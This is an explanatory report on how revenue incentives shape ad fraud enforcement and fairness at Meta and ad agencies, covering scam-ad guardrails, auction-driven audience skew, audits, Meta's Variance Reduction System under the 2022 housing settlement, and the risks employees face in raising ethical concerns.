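Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried higher legal risk. The allowance was about 4 per cent of that. The team could probably have removed more than 4 per cent of these ads, because another advertiser usually fills the empty space, which replaces some of the income. But blocking honest advertisers by mistake would have used up the allowance faster. If half the blocked income came from honest advertisers, removing a dollar's worth of scam ads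 would cost two dollars.

A team in this position has good reason to act only when it is nearly certain of fraud. Meta banned advertisers only if its systems predicted at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud, though Reuters does not link this threshold to the spending limit. Likely scammers below the threshold had to pay more to win an ad auction. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make them less competitive, and that in tests they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's revenue.

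Meta's executives also wanted to lower the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, and to 5.8 per cent in 2027. A cut of 2.8 percentage points in one year is hard to reconcile with a strict limit of 0.15 per cent per half-year, unless they expected replacement ads to recover nearly all the lost revenue. So Stone may be right that the limit was less strict than it sounds.

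Still, Meta staff did hold back on enforcement because of revenue. In May 2025 they found that 800 advertising accounts had placed $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly through Meta's Chinese agency partners. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners, and a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that had placed $2.8 million of the ads, a tenth of the total, and first wanted to confirm that growth staff had no objection. Meta said these numbers were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

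Meta disputes that it gains from fraud. Its director of global threat disruption told reporters in 2026 that "scams are bad for business" because they undermine trust in advertising, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. Meta said it had removed 159 million scam ads in 2025. Scam ads could both make Meta money and hurt its business, since an ad brings in revenue this quarter and the loss of trust may take years to show up in the accounts. A team with half-yearly revenue limits will notice the revenue much sooner than the loss of trust.

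The Taiwanese government told Meta to verify the identity of every advertiser or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. It then showed many of the blocked ads more often in other countries.

American authorities are now using the documents against Meta. Two senators cited the guardrails in a letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2025). Rhode Island sued Meta on 22 October 2026 and wants the court to make it give up its profits from scam ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Santa Clara County in California and the Consumer Federation of America had sued earlier that year. In September, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss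 Scam Ads Suit*).

No comparable figure for bias work seems to be public, so it is hard to say whether a team correcting group bias would get a larger allowance. The pressure to correct bias is probably weaker than the pressure to stop fraud, because fraud is a crime and its victims complain, while people left out of an ad's audience rarely do. But reducing bias may cost less, because a team can often do it by showing the same ad to different people, whereas removing a scammer means turning away a paying customer.

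### Should fairness be a KPI?

If staff neglect what the firm doesn't measure, the obvious remedy is to measure fairness too. In the example, suppose the firm rewards checks so that the analyst values each hour of checks at 1.2 instead of 1. At a bonus rate of 6, she then goes back to spending 15 hours on them. Andrus and colleagues also found that practitioners had to promise gains in some other KPI before they could analyse bias, an obstacle that a fairness KPI would remove.

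The usual objection is that people will improve the number without improving anything else. This could easily happen with the store card. Offers went to 300 of 1,000 qualified men and 180 of 1,000 qualified women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.60. Suppose the firm sets a target of 0.80, a common rule of thumb in American employment law. The team can reach it in at least three ways.

| What the team does | Men with offers | Women with offers | Ratio |
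|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 34 offers from men to women | 266 of 1,000 | 214 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Withdraws 75 offers from men | 225 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Tightens the definition of "qualified", which excludes 250 women who had no offer | 300 of 1,000 | 180 of 750 | 0.80 |

Moving offers to women is the only option that gets the card to more of them. It may lose a few sales, and withdrawing offers from men would lose more. Changing the definition loses none, so a team that also has a sales bonus would be tempted to choose it.

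The firm could expose both tricks by counting the women who receive an offer, since that number stays at 180. The team might then place the extra offers where women would barely notice them, so the firm would also have to count acceptances. Each new measure makes cheating harder but takes time to collect and check.

Meta's documents contain a possible real example. In 2024 its staff noticed that Japanese regulators were judging the company by searching its public Ad Library for scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Within a few months, they reported finding none for four days in a row. An internal document called the goal "prevalence perception", and a former Meta fraud investigator told Reuters it was "regulatory theater". Stone answered that the ads also disappeared from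 Meta's platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. The deletions did remove real scams, but once staff had cleaned up the searches that regulators used, those searches were no longer a reliable guide to the number of scams elsewhere.

Firms also cannot reward every fairness metric. Yan and colleagues' interviewees described thousands of user groups, many with too little data to make comparisons. If the KPI covers women and men, a team has less reason to look at race, disability or older women. This is the multitask problem again, except that the measured and unmeasured tasks are now both fairness work. A team that designs its own metrics, as these engineers did, can also choose one that its model already passes.

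The incentive may also be too weak. Early in 2025, Meta began paying its Chinese agencies a lower commission if they brought in too many scam ads. Reuters found little sign that many of them changed their methods, and the $28 million of rule-breaking ads appeared a few months later. It is unclear how much commission the agencies stood to lose, so a larger penalty might have worked.

Fairness is still worth measuring. Sales KPIs also encourage gaming, and firms respond by auditing them. A fairness KPI would probably work best as a minimum that a model has to meet before launch. People outside the sales team would choose the measure, set a fixed definition of who qualifies, and run some tests that the team can't predict. A minimum gives the team no reason to improve further once it has passed, but it is harder to trade away than one more item in a bonus formula. It would also give the fairness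 team a power closer to the lawyers' power to say no.

Nobody seems to have tested this in a sales team. Cowgill and colleagues rewarded accuracy, and the engineers interviewed by Yan and colleagues had no fairness bonus. A firm could randomly assign some teams a fairness minimum and others a smaller sales bonus, then have outsiders measure who received offers. The smaller bonus is worth testing because it gives staff no fairness number to manipulate. However, the firm would have to accept lost sales, and the manager who approved the trial would probably have a sales target too.

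## How ad auctions skew who sees an ad, and who pays to correct it

A sales team that met a fairness minimum could still reach a skewed audience, because the ad platform makes the last choice of who sees its ads. Whenever a space for an ad comes up on someone's screen, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives each ad a score and shows the one that scores highest:

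Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser offers for an action such as a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will take that action, and the quality term rates the ad's text and images. Advertisers usually give Meta a budget and let its software bid for them. Meta's software therefore controls every number in the formula, and advertisers don't see any of them, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

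### A job ad that reaches only men

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a job ad, and the platform predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1.5 per cent of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad scores $0.020 for a man ($1 × 0.02) and $0.015 for a woman. If a rival ad scores $0.018 for either, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, so a difference of half a percentage point in predicted click rates means that no women see it. To reach them, the employer would have to bid more than $1.20 for a woman's click, because $1.20 × 0.015 = $0.018.

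A quality bonus of $0.004 would also be enough, since it would raise the job ad's score for women to $0.019. Real auctions have many rivals with varying bids, so the skew is rarely this extreme.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026) explain in *Into the Unknown* that if two groups click at different rates, even perfectly accurate predictions will skew delivery. Competition can also skew delivery. If men and women were equally likely to click but a cosmetics firm would pay $0.025 to reach a woman, the employer would still lose the auctions for women.

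Someone has to pay to correct the skew. Suppose the employer wants to reach 30,000 women as well as 30,000 men, and auction winners pay what they bid. The men's 600 clicks cost $600, at $1 each, and the women's 450 clicks cost $540, at $1.20 each. The employer pays $90 more than if every click cost $1, which raises its average cost per click from $1.00 to about $1.09.

The platform could instead raise the ad's score for women and still charge $1 a click. It would then collect $450 for views the rival would have bought for $540, so it would lose the $90.

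If no one will pay to show the ad to more women, the platform can still make the audience equal by lowering the ad's score for men until hardly anyone sees it. Researchers call this levelling down. It closes the gap without helping any women, just as withdrawing store-card offers from men would.

### Audits of Facebook, LinkedIn and Google

In 2019 Facebook said that American housing officials had "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part in discrimination. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They used identical targeting for the ads they compared, so their choice of audience could not explain a difference in who saw them.

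| Ad | Audience it reached |
|---|---|
| Bodybuilding | Over 80% men |
| Cosmetics | Over 90% women |
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Taxi company jobs | 75% Black |

These are the most extreme results, and the researchers did not claim that job ads are generally this skewed. Budget as well as content affected who saw an ad. The same ad reached an audience that was more than 55 per cent men on a very low budget and less than 45 per cent men on a high one, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach.

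To find out whether the skew came from viewers' reactions, the researchers made the pictures more than 98 per cent transparent. People saw a white square, but Facebook's software could still read the image. The "male" and "female" pictures reached different audiences even so. Facebook was therefore using the picture to predict who would be interested, before it had any clicks to learn from.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested for skew that differences in qualifications could not explain. American law lets employers favour people with qualifications the job really requires, so Facebook could have argued that men are better qualified for lumber jobs. The researchers ran pairs of ads for jobs that needed similar qualifications but had different workforces. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers,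 but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are mostly women. Both ads in a pair ran at the same time, so rival bids and the mix of people online affected them equally.

Facebook's delivery of job ads was skewed by sex in a way that qualifications could not explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. This suggests that a large platform can sell job ads with less skew than Facebook had, though it doesn't prove that LinkedIn has none.

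The 2021 audit also raised the question of who is legally responsible for a skewed audience. The advertiser chooses a goal, such as clicks, and the platform's software selects viewers to meet it. If women click less often and the software therefore shows them the ad less, the advertiser and the platform can each blame the other. The platform may also be able to claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what others publish on them.

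AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, later replicated the 2019 findings with European users. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extended the work to education, which Meta's later correction system does not cover. Corpus and Koenecke cite a finding from earlier audits that ads for predatory colleges were more likely to reach Black users than white users, so the skew harmed the group that saw more of the ads.

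Corpus and Koenecke's own study is the closest to ordinary agency work. An American state agency wanted to tell people starting businesses about grants and advice. Because women own fewer businesses than men in the state, the agency wanted men and women to see its Google search ads equally often. A marketing vendor ran two campaigns with the same ads, keywords and daily budget. It set one to maximize clicks and the other to maximize conversions, which are visits where the person goes on to use the site.

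Over 31 weeks, men made up 55.0 per cent of the audience in the clicks campaign and 48.6 per cent in the conversions campaign, counting only viewers whose sex Google had inferred. Men clicked more often, while women were slightly more likely to convert. The researchers could not isolate the cause, but the vendor seems to have affected the mix of men and women just by choosing between two standard KPIs, neither of which refers to sex.

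The researchers then split each campaign into separate ones for men and women, with equal budgets. Spending in the clicks campaign was almost exactly equal, but men still got 52.2 per cent of the views because each view by a woman cost more. This method also left out everyone whose sex Google didn't know, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. Including them made the ads cheaper, but men's share was then 54.7 per cent, and the difference from the original 55.0 could be due to chance. Both versions cost more per view than the vendor's original campaign.

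### The 2022 settlement and Meta's correction system

The federal housing department opened a case against Facebook in August 2018 over its targeting options and its delivery of housing ads. The Justice Department sued in June 2022 and settled the case at the same time. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. That is less than a thousandth of the revenue that Meta's advertiser-vetting team was reportedly allowed to give up in half a year.

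The larger obligation was to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares an ad's eligible audience with the people who see the ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the last 30 days, with heavy users counting for more. "Variance" is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. For example, if half the eligible audience is women and women get 40 per cent of the views, the variance is 10 per cent.

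The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the court a timetable of targets. These are the ones for housing ads with more than 1,000 views:

| Share of ads that must meet the limit | By April 2023 | By December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex: variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Sex: variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race: variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race: variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% |

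Meta's engineers describe the system in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). As an ad runs, the VRS counts its views by sex, which users state in their profiles, and by race, which it estimates with BISG, the surname-and-address method that lenders use. It adds random noise to the counts to protect individuals' privacy. When the ad next enters an auction, a controller receives a summary of the viewer's past behaviour and the direction of the current gap. It predicts whether showing the ad to this person would narrow the gap, and the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by an amount based on that prediction. If too few women were seeing the hypothetical job ad, multiplying its $1 bid by 1.25 for a viewer who is probably a woman would raise its score to $0.01875, enough to beat the rival's $0.018.

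The controller never receives anyone's sex or race. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that a person's behaviour can indicate both, and that if the system works, the effect is the same as if it had used them directly.

Meta tested two versions for two weeks, one that only raised bids and one that also lowered them. The figures are reductions in the share of ads with more than 10 per cent variance.

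| Version | Sex | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

Lowering bids made the system considerably more effective, but it could also cause levelling down. The system is better at keeping an ad from people than at getting it to them. The engineers chose a bid increase that would have put a housing ad first in about 40 per cent of past auctions, and a decrease that would have put it last in about 85 per cent.

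When the system corrects for sex and race together, it uses a separate controller for each and raises the bid only if both signal an increase. Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too few Black people. For a white woman, only the sex controller signals an increase. In the version that also lowers bids, the system seems to lower the bid when the two signals differ. She would then be less likely to see the ad, even though it has reached too few women.

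### Testing the system from outside

The settlement required an independent reviewer to check Meta's figures. Meta pays the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies, runs no ads of its own and gets no information on costs.

To measure the costs, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns the VRS on, and once without the label. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than housing, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. Each ad had a $20 budget for 24 hours and targeted an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure variance by race and half by sex.

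The VRS reduced variance by race from above 10 per cent to below 10 per cent in all 18 pairs. Variance by sex needed less correction, because it was already below 5 per cent for 15 of the 18 ads without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the VRS ads, which partly assumes that the system works. Still, ads for golf and hair products are unlikely to have reached such similar audiences for any other reason.

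Ads with the VRS on reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 per cent. The researchers looked most closely at the hair-product ad, which they expected to reach mainly Black women without correction. In four of its six pairs, both of the groups they compared saw the ad less when the VRS was on. Levelling down therefore does occur in practice, though six pairs are too few to tell how often.

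The settlement's targets limit the gap between groups but don't set how many people an ad must reach. They also count views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance. And they count ads instead of audiences, so Meta had to keep race variance within 10 per cent for 81 per cent of housing ads but could choose which ones.

Imana and colleagues estimated how much that could matter using nearly 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. If Meta left out the largest 19 per cent of ads, 78.9 per cent of all views would go uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but readers of its public reports could not tell if it had.

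The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than the VRS did, and at a lower cost. Splitting the budget raised costs in the Google study, but the comparison there was with no correction, so the two results are compatible. Together, the studies suggest that correcting skew usually costs something, but that the VRS costs more than necessary.

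Advertisers cannot use this method where it matters most. Under Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, last updated in May 2026, advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products in the United States may not choose the sex of their audience or use bid multipliers. The rules are meant to stop employers from excluding women, but they also prevent an employer from paying $1.20 to reach them, so only Meta could split the budget for such ads.

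### Who pays, and who would volunteer

The client pays most of the visible cost of the VRS, and its agency has to explain the result. Suppose the furniture chain's agency has been finding new cardholders for $75 each. A 12 per cent increase would bring that to $84, above the client's limit of $80. The real increase might differ, because Imana and colleagues measured the cost of reaching people, not of finding customers. Meta does not tell advertisers what the VRS did to their bids, so the agency's report wouldn't mention it, and the agency would see only that its campaign had become less efficient.

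This gives agency staff no reason to ask for more correction. Advertisers outside the restricted categories can opt in to the VRS by labelling their campaigns as if they belonged to one, according to Corpus and Koenecke, but they would pay more without gaining much control. An agency might be tempted to leave the label off an ad that needs it, though Meta looks for such ads and refuses to run them.

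The VRS may cost Meta little revenue from the ads it corrects, because a $20 campaign brings in $20 whether it reaches 1,000 people or 900. Meta can therefore tolerate the system fairly easily, but it has little to gain from finding one that costs advertisers less. If Meta had to share the cost, for instance by charging the advertiser the original $1 for a click won at $1.25, its engineers would have a reason to look for one, but they might also have a reason to correct less. Imana and colleagues recommend sharing the cost, together with a rule that correction must not reduce an ad's total views. The rule would prevent the platform from saving money by just showing the ad less to the overrepresented group.

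Meta voluntarily extended its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to job and credit ads, so those ads provide the best evidence on whether it would correct skew without being forced to. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label.

| Label | Share of the audience that was Black |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment (voluntary VRS) | 55–60% |
| Housing (VRS under court order) | 43–44% |

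The correct figure was an estimated 42 per cent. The voluntary version closed only a small part of the gap, and variance stayed above the 10 per cent limit set for housing ads. This was one product shown to three audiences, and the difference could have a technical cause. A simple explanation, though, is that a court could enforce the housing targets, while nobody outside Meta had set any for jobs or credit.

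The same comparison suggests that discrimination law can be a strong incentive for a platform, at least when it comes with a numerical target and someone to check that the platform meets it. Under the VRS, Meta's engineers also had a fairness target that the business had to meet, which most of the practitioners in earlier interview studies lacked.

Even then, compliance depended on what the law measured. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and regulators from the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) recommends a better order that would count people instead of views, apply to large campaigns as well as small ones, forbid levelling down, and extend to insurance, education and health care. Ebadolahi also recommends making any extra cost to advertisers visible and keeping it as low as possible.

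The American government has since moved away from such orders. In April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the changes in credit, housing and consumer protection described earlier followed in 2026. Platforms still face some federal risk. The complaint against Meta alleged that its algorithms relied in part on sex and race, and a claim that software used those traits directly doesn't depend on disparate impact. But an outsider can usually show only that the audience was skewed, not which inputs the software used.

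In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job ads to Dutch users discriminated by sex. It held the platform responsible for a skew that the advertisers had not requested. The institute's rulings are not binding, so the decision puts less pressure on Meta than a court order would.

### Since 27 June 2026

The settlement bound Meta for only four years, and court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether the VRS is still running. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have said publicly what would happen to it.

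The public record of Meta's compliance was already incomplete. Meta owed the Justice Department a compliance report every four months. The department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five reviews by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. Five more should have followed before the settlement ended, but the page has not changed since January 2025.

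Meta's restrictions on targeting seem to still be in place. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, compared Meta's help page on the restricted categories on 28 June and 1 August and found only trivial edits. But those restrictions date from a separate settlement in 2019, so Meta could keep them and switch off the VRS without changing the page.

The Justice Department had also promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations while the settlement lasted. That promise has now expired, so in principle the department could bring a new case if housing ads became skewed again, though this seems unlikely under current policy. Meta still has some reason to keep the VRS, because private plaintiffs and states can sue and it has already paid to build the system. The evidence from job and credit ads suggests that Meta could also keep the VRS but let it correct less of the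 skew.

An outsider could find out by repeating the 36 paired tests, which would cost $1,440 (72 ads at $20 each) plus the researchers' time. Nobody appears to have published such a test since June.

### What automation leaves to agency staff

Meta is also taking over decisions that agency staff used to make. In August 2026 it told some advertisers that they would no longer be able to exclude whole platforms or individual placements, which are the positions where an ad can appear, such as Facebook's search results or the breaks between short videos. Meta's software could then show any ad on any of its apps. Meta had not given a date for the change when Hutchinson (2026) reported it on 20 August in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*.

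Placement can affect fairness because the users of one app or feature may differ in age or sex from the users of another. Previously, an agency that noticed one placement taking most of a job ad's budget and reaching few older women could exclude that placement. Under the new arrangement, its staff could see the result but not correct it in that way, and they could truthfully tell the client that the platform had chosen where the ad ran.

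Taking controls away from advertisers can help fairness, because an advertiser who wants to discriminate has fewer ways to do it when the software makes the choices. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity", and Meta later removed many such options. However, the software usually optimizes for the advertiser's KPI, and the audits found skew when targeting was neutral and delivery was left to the platform.

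Agency staff still control an ad's picture, budget and goal, and the audits suggest that all three can change who sees it. An analyst could run a job ad with two different photographs, or switch a campaign's goal from clicks to completed applications, and compare the share of women in each audience. This test requires no access to the platform's software, but it takes a few days and part of the client's budget, and the version that reaches more women may cost more per click.

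## What it costs an employee to raise a concern

An analyst who runs that test and finds that one photograph reaches far fewer women still has to get someone to use the other one. At an agency, she would normally tell the account manager, who might tell the client, whose marketing director would decide. At a technology company, the product manager in charge of the launch would usually decide. Either way, she has less power than the person who can fix the problem, and that person's employer probably judges them on sales or launch dates.

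In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 people who work on software, about one in seven of them data scientists. Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (38 per cent) said their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical. The researchers also asked people who saw ethical problems in their employer's software what they could do about those problems.

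| Question | Answered "rarely" or "never" |
|---|---|
| Did you give your view to senior colleagues? | 23 of 122 (19%) |
| Were you able to intervene? | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| Did your view influence the product? | 31 of 116 (27%) |

Most of these people could therefore act at least some of the time. Those who often gave their views were also more likely to say that their views had influenced the product. Speaking up may work, or people may speak up where managers already listen. The survey covered any harm to users or society, and respondents described privacy problems most often, so the figures for bias alone could be quite different.

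Developers in another survey expected less of themselves. Most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position, and over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports these findings from a paper by researchers in Oslo on 421 developers surveyed in 2024.

### Who agreed to talk

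*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer than either survey to showing what happens to a concern inside a company. It draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four others worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and the researchers included them to learn how product teams see the ethics staff. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees, so the study offers little direct evidence about a small agency or a regional retailer.

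The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get those 25 interviews. Many declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, because company lawyers had warned them about intellectual property, or because they worried about privacy. Others gave no reason. Four participants refused to be recorded, even though the researchers promised to change their names.

The study probably misses the people with the most to lose, so it may understate the risk of speaking up. It could also overstate how badly companies behave, since former employees with a grievance are freer to talk and have more reason to. Still, some people whose job was to raise ethical concerns refused to take part because they thought it unsafe to discuss that job with an academic, even anonymously, which is itself evidence that speaking up is risky.

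### Where a concern stalls

Ethics staff had trouble getting help that took time or money, though they rarely met open hostility. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, said that everyone was happy to help. Product managers controlled the time and money, so they decided whether a team could collect a new dataset, relabel an old one or even run a fairness test. Executives set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. Sam, who had left a large company for a non-profit, recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

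The ethics staff usually had no authority to insist, so they relied on persuasion. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had influence on a product team and make sure those people were in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, needed engineers' help but was careful not to message them too often.

The ethics staff found it harder to persuade product teams because the teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a correction could mean starting again. Interviewees who had joined at the design stage reported much better experiences, since changing direction then took little work.

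Some concerns probably never reached an ethics team. Siva, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface". But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Only six replied, a very small sample, and just one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

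When a concern did reach the right manager, it had to compete with the company's North Star metrics, another instance of the multitask problem. James was an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, even though a launch could go ahead without proof that it was harmless. He never saw evidence that strong, and the company's data systems were badly suited to producing it.

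Product teams also feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate. Dave said he often heard this concern but had not seen accuracy drop. Engineers who agreed to test a model wanted to know what score it had to reach, such as 80 or 85 per cent. The ethics staff often couldn't tell them because neither the law nor the company had set a required score.

Reorganisations then undid some of the progress. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. Such disruption hurts any team, but it probably hurts ethics staff more than lawyers. A new product manager still needs the lawyers' approval, whereas an ethics worker who relied on the previous manager's goodwill has to win over the new one.

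Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, a gap between what a company says and what it does. Their interviewees sometimes succeeded, but that depended heavily on who happened to be on the product team.

### Who takes the risk

An employee who delays a launch can hurt her own performance review and her colleagues'. Sam called arguing loudly for slowing down "a risky thing to do". Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because of the pressure. He expected that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He also felt that more senior people should make such decisions.

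Many interviewees thought raising a concern was riskier for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, who is Black, said that the people most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination, and that she felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible. Some of the replies reminded her of racist internet forums, and she had to answer them diplomatically. Interviewees also cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported, as proof of what could happen to someone who spoke up.

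The survey by Olson and colleagues seems to point the other way. Women were more likely than men to feel that their employer valued their opinions on ethics, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say their views had influenced the product. But the two largest groups in the sample were white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South, with about 60 people in each, so the researchers could not cleanly separate the effects of race, sex and country. A third of the respondents lived in Africa, where a Black employee may well belong to the majority in her office, unlike Ayesha at her American technology company.

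The survey therefore doesn't refute the interviews. But the interviews contain only a handful of personal accounts, and nobody has measured how much greater the risk is.

### When the client owns the brief

At an agency, even the most senior manager may lack the power to fix a biased campaign, because the client controls the brief and the budget and can take both to another agency. Suppose the furniture chain runs ten campaigns a year at $400,000 each, and its agency keeps 10 per cent, or $400,000. If the account director sees a 5 per cent risk of losing the account if she complains about a skewed audience, the expected cost of complaining is $20,000 in annual fees. She might still speak up if she thought the client would be grateful, for example because the campaign was missing good customers or risked a lawsuit.

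For a 2004 paper on how agency staff deal with such conflicts, Minette Drumwright and Patrick Murphy interviewed more than 50 advertising practitioners at 29 agencies in eight cities. Notre Dame News' *Study finds moral myopia and muteness in marketing* gives their two main terms: moral myopia, a failure to see that a decision raises an ethical issue, and moral muteness, an unwillingness to talk about an issue one has seen.

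The people with moral myopia justified themselves in various ways. Some believed that consumers were too clever for advertising to fool, or blamed society for the ads' faults. Others left moral questions to the law. An agency president said of his heavily regulated industry, "It's really hard to be unethical in this business, even if you tried." Some had worked so closely with a client that they had adopted its point of view, which Drumwright calls "going native".

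Employees who stayed silent often felt unable to refuse a client, or feared that one objection would lead to many more. Some kept their personal values separate from their work. *Business Ethics Is Not an Oxymoron*, Dawson's account of a talk by Drumwright, describes a woman with a young daughter who was offended by ads with models who looked as if they were taking heroin, but who thought the client had a right to run them. Others refused to work on cigarette accounts yet accepted bonuses that depended partly on those accounts, according to Baptist News Global.

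Some practitioners did raise ethical issues with colleagues and clients and suggest alternatives. Drumwright (2007), in *Advertising Ethics*, a review of the field, says they did not differ systematically from the others in age, seniority, gender, job or background. But nearly all of them worked at agencies where people discussed ethics openly and shared clear standards. This suggests that the workplace matters more than individual character, although people who care about ethics may also seek out such agencies.

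A small study supports the idea that people set their own standards aside at work. Lee Wilkins and Renita Coleman gave advertising professionals an online test of moral reasoning, which 65 completed, according to the trade publication O'Dwyer's. As a group, the 65, who were not a random sample, scored below American adults in general. They also reasoned less well about dilemmas in advertising than about those in other professions, which suggests they could have reasoned better about their own.

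All this evidence is old, as Drumwright and Murphy finished their interviews before Enron collapsed in 2001. Their examples also mostly concern the content of ads. It could be unfair to call a data scientist morally short-sighted if her campaign reports don't show which groups an ad missed.

Awareness may have improved since then. The Page Center's *When AI speeds up advertising, ethical thinking can slow down* reports that most practitioners can readily name bias as an ethical issue in AI but find it harder to apply such concepts to actual decisions, especially under pressure. If that is typical, failing to notice ethical issues (myopia) may now be a smaller problem at agencies than failing to raise them (muteness).

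Khozyainova (2022) interviewed seven marketing managers in the Netherlands for a master's thesis, *Artificial intelligence in digital marketing*. They said that clients and bosses often wanted to "cross the line", and that refusing could mean losing business to a rival. One had objected when his manager looked for ways to avoid a legally compliant cookie banner. Another disapproved of a cold-calling service that her boss paid for, but kept her reaction to herself: "I'm like, come on, in my mind".

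All seven interviewees said they felt safe raising concerns, but people above them decided whether to act. Feeling safe may therefore show only that the concerns were easy to ignore. Clients had more influence. After one interviewee's company published an article that some clients thought exposed them, several clients left, and the company began to warn clients before publishing.

For another master's thesis, *Ethics in Social Media Marketing*, Randolfi (2025) interviewed ten social media marketers. Those inside organisations reported a stronger emphasis on money than freelancers did. This is a little surprising, since a freelancer who loses a client loses income directly. One possible explanation is that a freelancer can turn down a job without asking a manager, but ten interviews are too few to settle the question.

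Data scientists at agencies may have even less influence than these marketers because they join projects late. Malone writes in *Team Optimization*, a trade column from about 2019, that colleagues see data scientists as specialists and don't want to bother them with meetings, and that colleagues at agencies also don't want to give them part of the budget. By the time they join, others have made the main decisions and tell them what to do. Malone, a data scientist at an analytics vendor, was complaining about inefficiency, not bias. But if she is right, an agency's data scientist may first see the furniture chain's list of best customers after colleagues have persuaded the client to approve the audience, and questioning the list would mean reopening that decision.

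### The insiders' memo and the industry census

In January 2026, a group of senior British advertising professionals released an anonymous memo accusing their industry of moral failure. They said agencies were helping platforms that spread hatred, defending the fossil fuel industry and abandoning diversity commitments. The group had at least 15 members, some with more than 20 years' experience, according to DeSmog's *Whistleblowers Warn That Ad Industry Is Fuelling Online Hatred and Climate Crisis*. Inside Track, a non-profit, brought them together and speaks for them.

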